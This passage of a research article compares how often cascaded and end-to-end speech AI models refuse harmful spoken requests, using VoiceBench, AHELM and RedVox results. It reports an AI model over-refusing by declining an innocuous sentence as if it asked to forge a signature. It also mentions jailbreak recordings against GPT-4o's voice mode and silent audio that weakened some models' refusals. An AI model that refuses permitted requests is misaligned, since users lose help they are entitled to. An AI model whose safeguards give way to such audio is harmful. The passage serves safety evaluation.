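The 87-point gap is much wider than the 49-point gap that Peng and colleagues found for LLaMA-Omni, probably because they counted harmful answers instead of failures to refuse. This difference matters even more for VITA and the two Mini-Omni models. VITA did no better than guessing on most of the spoken multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to refuse some requests because it misunderstood them.

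The end-to-end models DiVA, Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-Audio refused about as many spoken requests as the cascades did. GPT-4o-Audio refused 98.7%, although it could not be tested on text alone. In later runs of the benchmark, two versions of Ultravox built on Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.5% and 98.7% of the spoken requests, slightly more than the Llama cascade. Speech models built on the same backbone can therefore refuse nearly all of the benchmark's spoken requests or almost none.

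These results are limited because the models are old and the requests are easy to refuse. The first version of *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) already included nearly all of the table's refusal rates, and the requests are openly harmful and widely used. Foo and Lee used a different voice and a smaller set of requests, drawn mostly from the same source, and found a refusal rate of only 83% for Ultravox.

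### AHELM and the missing experiment

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio models from Stanford and other institutions, includes three cascades that combine an OpenAI speech recognizer with GPT-4o. The cascades refused 97.8% to 98.9% of the spoken requests in its safety test, while two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4%. These rates are consistent with a test of 180 recordings, which would mean the five systems differ by at most three refusals.

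Other end-to-end models refused far fewer requests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53.3%, Qwen2.5-Omni at 51.1% and Qwen2-Audio at 46.7%. This difference cannot be attributed to the cascades' design, because all three cascades contain GPT-4o and none contains a Gemini or Qwen model. GPT-4o Audio is a closer comparison, but OpenAI has not disclosed how similar its language model is to the text version of GPT-4o.

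The recordings in *AHELM* also come from a study of jailbreaks against GPT-4o's voice mode, so the results are weak evidence of how models respond to plain requests. That may be why Qwen2-Audio refused fewer than half of the *AHELM* recordings but 96.7% of those in *VoiceBench*. *AHELM* has no typed version of the test, so nobody can calculate a refusal gap from it.

No published study, including those from 2026, appears to have set out to compare refusals in cascades and end-to-end models with matched backbones. Such a study could start with Ultravox and DiVA, whose text backbones are public, and measure five refusal rates on the same requests:

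| Language model | Input | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | Typed request | Baseline |
| Original backbone | Recognizer's transcript | Effect of transcription errors |
| End-to-end model | Typed request | Effect of audio training in text |
| End-to-end model | Recognizer's transcript | Effect of transcription errors after audio training |
| End-to-end model | Recording | Effect of receiving encoded speech |

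Comparing the last two rows would be especially useful, but existing tests don't do this. Both rows use the same weights and start from the same recording. If the model refuses the transcript but answers the recording, a developer could restore the refusal by transcribing the speech first. If it answers both, the cause is either a transcription error or a weakness in the language model, and testing the typed request would show which. Repeating the test with increasing noise would show how quickly a cascade's refusal rates for spoken and typed requests diverge.

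### Designs that combine both routes

Some systems keep the audio but still have part of a cascade's protection. DeSTA2.5's language model, for example, receives a transcript alongside the audio features and may refuse because of the transcript. Its refusal rates for spoken and typed requests could still differ, because typed requests have no audio features. In RedVox, adding a silent recording to typed requests made several models less safe, and audio features could affect DeSTA2.5 similarly. Researchers could test this by removing the audio features and counting refusals again.

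IBM's Granite-speech is effectively a cascade when it answers spoken questions. It uses the same base weights to transcribe a question and to answer it, but the answer depends only on the transcript, so the argument for parity between spoken and written requests applies. OpenAI's moderation of GPT-4o's voice conversations also relied on transcripts, but such a check can only catch requests that the moderation model classifies as harmful.

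Developers can also train an end-to-end model to imitate a cascade, as Microsoft did with part of Phi-4-Multimodal's training data. When Fathullah and colleagues did this with audiobook recordings and Llama-2-chat's responses to the transcripts, some refusals entered the training data by accident. One old-fashioned sentence containing a signature led Llama to apologize and decline to forge a signature. Training on that response teaches the encoder to trigger refusals from speech, but it also copies an over-refusal. DiVA's developers used imitation too, which may be why its refusal gap in *VoiceBench* was only one point.

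### What a cascade guarantees

A cascade treats a correctly transcribed request the same way its language model treats typed text, so it handles that request only as safely as the model would. In *VoiceBench*, GPT-4o failed to refuse nine of the 520 requests when they were typed, and the cascade built on it also failed to refuse nine when they were spoken. A cascade built on Vicuna, which had no safety training, would readily answer harmful requests in either medium.

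A cascaded system also over-refuses as much as its text model does and has the same weaknesses in particular languages. It misses any danger that only the voice or background sound reveals. For plain requests, though, a developer can improve spoken refusals by replacing or retraining the text model, without collecting any speech. The developer can measure the remaining risk separately by transcribing a sample of users' recordings and comparing the transcripts with what the users said. The share that differs is the most that speech could add to or subtract from the refusal rate.
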